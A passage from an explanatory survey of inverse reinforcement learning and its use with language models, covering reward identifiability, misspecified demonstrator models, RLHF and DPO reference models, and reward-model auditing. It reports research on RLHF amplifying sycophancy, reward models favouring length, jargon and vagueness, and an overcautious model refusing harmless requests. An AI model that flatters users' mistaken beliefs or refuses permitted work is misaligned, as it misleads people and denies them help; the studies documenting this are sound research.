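Deadlines can also help separate immediate from future rewards. At the last step, only the immediate reward and a known terminal reward matter, while earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this change in behaviour identifies a reward that stays the same over time. In a deterministic environment, for example, the reward can be identified if the demonstrator can wait in the starting state, can reach every state within some number of steps, and has at least one more step than that before the deadline. The learner needs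 the action probabilities at each time step, which requires many demonstrations of the same task.

### Fewer features, fewer changes and distances

Returning to a short list of linear features can also rule out most shaping terms, because a weighted sum of a few features can't represent them. If "riverside" is the only feature, its weight at the junction is unique, but wrong for a driver who likes left turns. Adding "left" makes the weights ambiguous again.

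*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, with a linear reward, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, even if the demonstrations don't cover every state. The paper measures this error using the curvature of the learner's objective, so changes in the weights that don't affect behaviour don't add to the error. At the junction, the sum of the two weights has a standard error of about 0.25 after 100 trips and 0.025 after 10,000, but the extra trips don't reduce the uncertainty about how that sum divides between "left" and "riverside". The result also holds when the assumed reward is wrong, though the learner then approaches the best-fitting weights rather than the true ones.

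The ambiguity is worse if the reward can change over time, because each time step then has its own free reward values. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces it by looking for the reward that changes least often. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and starts a new reward only when the current one can no longer explain the policy. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable amount of computation. In a second version, the features are unknown and the learner looks for the smallest number of features that can express the reward. This requires minimizing the rank of a matrix, which they replace with an easier, approximate problem.

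Preferring rewards with few nonzero entries doesn't always decide between two candidates. For example, a reward of ln 4 for turning left and a reward of ln 4 for the river road each have one nonzero entry.

*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* restricts the reward differently, replacing the weighted sum with a distance from an ideal point that the learner estimates. A state's reward is minus half the squared distance between its features and that point. This can represent a museum visitor's preference for standing two metres from an exhibit, whereas a reward linear in distance from the exhibit can only favour being nearer or farther away. Each feature contributes separately when the distance is the ordinary one, but in a curved, hyperbolic space the effect of one feature depends on the others.

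The researchers tested the method on a grid of coloured objects, where the true reward was positive near both of two colours and negative near only one of them. With many demonstrations, the hyperbolic versions led to better behaviour than a linear reward, ordinary distance or a neural network, including on four new arrangements of the objects. In a museum gallery, the best hyperbolic version predicted visitors' paths more accurately than a neural network, with 15 parameters instead of 1,601. Only four of the 26 recorded paths were available for testing, so the museum result is weak evidence. The new arrangements are a better test of generalization, but the actions had the same effects in them as in the original grid.

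### When the model of behaviour is wrong

So far the learner has known how the demonstrator turns a reward into choices. Skalse and Abate (2023) ask what happens when this assumption is wrong. They treat a model of behaviour as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Suppose the learner assumes the function $f$, but the demonstrator follows a different function $g$. The learner then looks for a reward $R_1$ that satisfies

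$$f(R_1)=g(R_2),$$

where $R_2$ is the true reward. The assumed model is robust to this error if every such $R_1$ is equivalent to $R_2$. It must also lead to an equivalent reward when the assumption is right, and it must be able to produce every policy that $g$ can.

Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Under the stricter definition, the maximum causal entropy model is robust to only one kind of error, a wrong weight on the entropy. This error multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

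Another error can reverse the inferred preference among the three routes to work. A driver who follows the turn-based model can take the separate route most often even though the other two are each better by 0.3. A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy infers from that driver's trips that the separate route is better by 0.393. This apparent preference comes from the driver considering one turn at a time.

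Skalse and Abate find that the turn-based model tolerates more error when the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policies. It then works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. When the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about how reliably the demonstrator chooses better actions. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no error in either case.

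None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even if only the optimal policies matter. Suppose the driver's discount factor is 0.99, the learner assumes 0.98, and the driver turns left half the time. A reward of −1,000 for turning left and 1,020.4 for the river road one step later fits perfectly, because the two cancel at a discount factor of 0.98. At 0.99, the same reward favours turning left by 10.2, so a driver with that reward would turn left almost every time.

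Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure such errors as a distance between two rewards, from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, and two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common. The only exceptions are trivial, such as environments where actions make no difference.

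They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can cause errors of almost any size on this scale. A driver who takes the river road on 50.1% of trips gets a weight of 0.004, and one who takes it on 49.9% gets −0.004, so nearly identical behaviour leads to opposite inferred preferences. Requiring the reward to have a certain overall size doesn't help, because shaping terms could make up nearly all of it.

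These are worst cases over all possible rewards. A learner that penalizes large weights would be unlikely to choose −1,000 and 1,020.4 to explain an even split. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards could avoid some of the problems, but only if the set contains the true reward.

Learning the model of behaviour together with the reward can produce useless solutions, even with a preference for the simplest combination of the two. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2018 proof of this by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. For example, a driver who dislikes rivers but systematically favours the worse road would also take the river road 80% of the time.

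Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a similar warning but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They show that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, for any data set there is a demonstrator whose policy is extremely close to the assumed one but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This demonstrator's probabilities differ from the assumed ones only at the exact actions in the data. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

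Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward's parameters, curves downwards at some minimum rate $k$. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most $2/k$ times the average relative entropy between the true and assumed policies, so improving the model of behaviour lowers the bound on the error. They also bound this relative entropy when the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong, but these bounds can be too loose to be informative. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound on the relative entropy is 20.

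The simulations were more encouraging than the bounds. On small grids, demonstrators either underestimated how often they would slip or were too short-sighted, and the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the assumed model of the demonstrator. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. Many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the way these people played.

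But in each of these tests, the learner had to find only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward, and Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases. At the junction, raising the reward for turning left and lowering the reward for the river road by the same amount doesn't change any probability, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the guarantee doesn't apply. A learner with a separate weight for every state and action has at least as many such directions as there are states.

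## Language models and the choice of baseline

The reward for a language model usually comes from a neural network, so the data don't determine it uniquely either. Developers normally keep a copy of the model from before tuning, and this copy, rather than the usual uniform distribution, is the baseline for how the model would behave without the reward.

### Tuning with a reference model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text and then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers tune the language model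 to produce high-scoring answers.

A model that only chased the score could drift towards strange answers for which the reward model is unreliable. To prevent this, developers penalize departures from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was when this stage began. For each prompt, they maximize

$$E_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

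where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the price of departing from the reference. The sum is the relative entropy of the tuned model from the reference.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the relative entropy of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the relative entropy is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, though actual training only approximates it.

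This is the exponential formula with the reference model as the baseline. The developers choose the reward and $\beta$, which determine the averages, whereas in the die example the given average determined the weight.

### The reward implied by a tuned model

The formula also works backwards. Given a tuned model and its reference, the reward must have been

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

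The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. If we treat a whole answer as a single step, potential shaping adds a term of this kind.

Suppose a tuned model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The implied advantage of A is the log-odds of A under the tuned model minus the log-odds under the reference:

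| Reference's share of A | Implied advantage of A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.386 | The model likes A |
| 80% | 0 | The model is indifferent |
| 90% | −0.811 | The model dislikes A |

More answers from the tuned model would not help us choose between these interpretations. For a driver, the right baseline is a matter of judgement, but for a language model we can often look up which model the tuning started from. Even with that model as the baseline, the implied reward measures only the effect of the tuning. If both models give A 80% of the time, the tendency towards A is real but came from earlier training.

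When the reference model isn't available, *Reward Auditor* (2025), a framework for testing reward models, sets the reference probability of every answer to 1. With two answers, this has the same effect as an even baseline, so A's advantage is 1.386 whatever the real reference was. This substitution also tends to penalize long answers, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. If every token has a probability of one half under both models, a 50-token answer and a 100-token answer score the same with the reference, but without it the longer one scores 34.7 lower.

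### Choices between two answers

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

When people compare two answers, their choice can be described by the Boltzmann model with two options. If they prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, A's reward is higher by ln 4, or about 1.386. The baseline gives both answers equal probability because someone with no preference would choose each half the time. How often a language model writes either answer doesn't affect this baseline.

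The reference model matters again when developers use that reward for tuning, because the same human preference can produce different models from different references. With an advantage of 1.386 and $\beta$ equal to 1, a reference that gives A 50% of the time leads to a tuned model that gives it 80% of the time. References that give A 80% and 90% of the time lead to 94.1% and 97.3%.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, combined the two formulas. They substituted the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry model, where the prompt-only term cancels. If $\rho(y)$ is an answer's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference, the result is

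$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y_1)^\beta}{\rho(y_1)^\beta+\rho(y_2)^\beta}.$$

Developers can then fit the language model directly to people's comparisons by maximum likelihood, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Under mild assumptions, this loses no generality, because every reward in the Bradley-Terry model differs from some implied reward by a term that depends only on the prompt. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, this method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF and did at least as well at summarizing and dialogue.

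The reference also affects how much DPO learns from each comparison. The size of an update is proportional to the probability, under the current implied reward, that the rejected answer wins. Suppose the current model gives answer A 80% of the time and a person prefers A. This probability is 0.20 if the reference gives A 50% of the time, 0.50 if it gives A 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it gives A 90% of the time. *Pre-DPO* (2025) therefore treats the reference as a way to weight the data, and proposes using a more informative reference than the starting model. A reference chosen to improve training in this way no longer describes an indifferent model.

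### Length, format and agreement

A reward model can infer that people value a feature that merely accompanies what they prefer, as the learner did with the riverside road. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of widely used reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. A model with list format as its only feature would give it a weight of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.641, even if people chose those answers for their content.

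To separate such features from content, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate length, list format, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each exaggerated answer without the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Each feature was tested on 100 questions, and three people judged each pair. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. This is good evidence that the reward models give higher scores for the features themselves, although a rewrite may change other things too.

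To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training comparisons in which the answer people had chosen beat an exaggerated version of the one they had rejected. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list format and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeableness. The models had already favoured agreeable answers less often than people did, so the correction moved them further from human judgement. This is a failure if the aim is to predict people's choices, but may not be if the aim is to give them better answers.

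Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, often called sycophancy, shows how the baseline and the reward interact. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that tuning makes agreement more common exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model. If agreeing earns 1.386 more reward than disagreeing and $\beta$ is 1, tuning raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 80%, but a reference model that agrees 1% of the time rises only to 3.9%.

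Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

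Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that is itself a relative-entropy problem. The problem is to find the distribution closest to the tuned model, which serves as the baseline, that agrees no more often than the reference does. For each prompt, the solution subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer, and this penalty is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. In the example where agreement rose from 50% to 80%, the penalty is 1.386. Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism but not this correction, which also requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

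### Corrections that move the problem

Removing one unwanted feature can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. They compared no penalty with two penalty sizes and repeated each run four times:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
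| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Tuning without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline.

Shapira and colleagues' analysis helps explain such side effects. When $\beta$ is large, a small change to the reward shifts the average of any feature by approximately the covariance between the feature and that change, divided by $\beta$. A length penalty therefore raises confidence if shorter answers tend to be more confident. This covariance depends on which answers the reference model tends to write, so the same penalty could have a different effect with another reference model.

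Lamparth and colleagues proved that the effect of correcting a reward model can depend on the reference model. They constructed four cases with the same reward, correction and test data, and changed only the reference model. The correction worked cleanly in one case. In two others, it shifted the problem to another feature, and in one of these it also lowered the true reward. In the fourth, it removed too much and lowered the true reward. No test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can distinguish these cases, even if the tester knows the true reward. They recommend tuning a model on the corrected reward and measuring other features as well. None of the 30 published studies they reviewed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had worked cleanly.

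In *One Bias After Another* (2026), researchers removed a direction associated with agreement from reward models' internal representations, with mixed results. They measured how often a reward model that had initially favoured the right answer switched to a wrong one suggested by the user. This rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on a set of varied reasoning questions, but rose from 75.6% to 88.7% for another on mathematics questions.

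A list of named features makes unwanted weights easier to find. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into separately scored behaviours. It used 89 of these as features in a linear reward, fitted to rankings by three language models following the same principles. Although the principles discourage sycophancy, its weight was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Penalizing sycophancy made all three models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user had said they liked it, including for kinds of text absent from the training data.

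Leaving a feature out can also be useful. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference data to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Models tuned with ordinary neural reward models learned much of this bias, while those tuned with the linear reward changed little. The linear reward had a feature for whether the model treated men and women differently, but none for which group benefited. This omission kept the reward model from learning an unwanted preference, unlike in the driver example, where a missing feature hid a real one. The protection is incomplete because other features may correlate with the stereotype.

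### Learning from expert answers

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews much of the work that applies IRL directly to language models. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which fully determines the next state. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, ordinary fine-tuning on expert answers is equivalent to a form of IRL. It extracts a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model, measured relative to a chosen baseline, and uses that reward for further training.

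Other methods train a critic alongside the language model. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the critic learns to distinguish expert answers from the model's, while the model learns to write answers that pass for an expert's. The model can therefore learn to reason from examples, without a program that checks its answers. But the critic's scores depend on the current model's weaknesses. If the model matched the experts perfectly, the critic could no longer tell their answers apart, even though the experts' preferences hadn't changed.

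*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar method to learn a reward for whole solutions, sections of them or single steps. It uses the same reward to train the model, choose among its answers and locate errors in its reasoning. The last two uses are a harder test of the reward, because it has to be informative outside the training process that produced it.

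### Reconstructing the reward behind a tuned model

An auditor may instead want to know what reward shaped an existing model. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, then tried to recover the reward. They assumed this reward was linear in a language model's internal representation of the text, and looked for weights that gave non-toxic answers from the tuned model higher rewards than toxic answers from the original one.

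The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger, slightly better than the reward used in tuning. The higher accuracy is a questionable sign of success, because a faithful reconstruction would also have reproduced that reward's mistakes. The researchers had also selected the answers by toxicity, the quality they wanted to infer. In a simpler test with single adjectives, the rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was only 0.40.

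In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Their reward is also linear in features from a fixed network. They treat each answer from the tuned model as preferred to one from the original model, apply the Bradley-Terry formula, and update the distribution over several rounds of data. When they retrained the original model on the average inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

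They interpret a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, but their approximation treats the weights as independent. If two features always occur together, like "riverside" and "toll-free", the data can identify only the sum of their weights, yet the approximation becomes more certain about each weight as data accumulate. A narrow distribution can therefore hide an ambiguity that no amount of similar data would resolve.

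Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a neural network for the reward and build explicitly on MaxEnt IRL with the original model as the baseline. For each prompt, the learner sees one answer from the tuned model and four from the original, and has to identify the tuned model's answer. The probability that candidate $i$ is the right one is

$$\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j \pi(y_j\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)}.$$

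A learner that predicts these probabilities perfectly has therefore learned the log of the ratio, which is the implied reward divided by $\beta$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. For the model that gives A 80% of the time, the learner would infer an advantage for A of 1.386, 0 or −0.811, depending on which original model supplied the other answers.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models they had tuned with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84–88% of pairs of answers. The researchers also tuned the original model with the inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to those of the first tuned model in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean the two models' answers were equally good.

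The comparison with known rewards is stronger evidence than the retraining test. If the inferred reward is exactly the log of the ratio, tuning the same original model on it with $\beta$ equal to 1 necessarily reproduces the tuned model, however that model was created. Retraining therefore tests how accurately the network learned the ratio. A test with a different starting model would show more about whether the reward applies elsewhere. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy, and aim only for one that explains the change in behaviour.

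To make the reward readable, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In a model that wrote overly long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, including ones for repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. In an overly cautious model, penalizing its suspicious features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% without reducing refusals of harmful ones. Identifying such features requires perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so the method is less useful for problems that nobody has noticed.

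*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) looks for less expected objectives by having a language model propose them in plain words. The method adds one objective at a time to explain the part of the reward that earlier ones miss, and checks that the corresponding behaviour changes predictably during tuning. When the researchers knew the true objectives, the method accounted for over 90% of the tuned behaviour. In a study of safety training, it detected a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely found.
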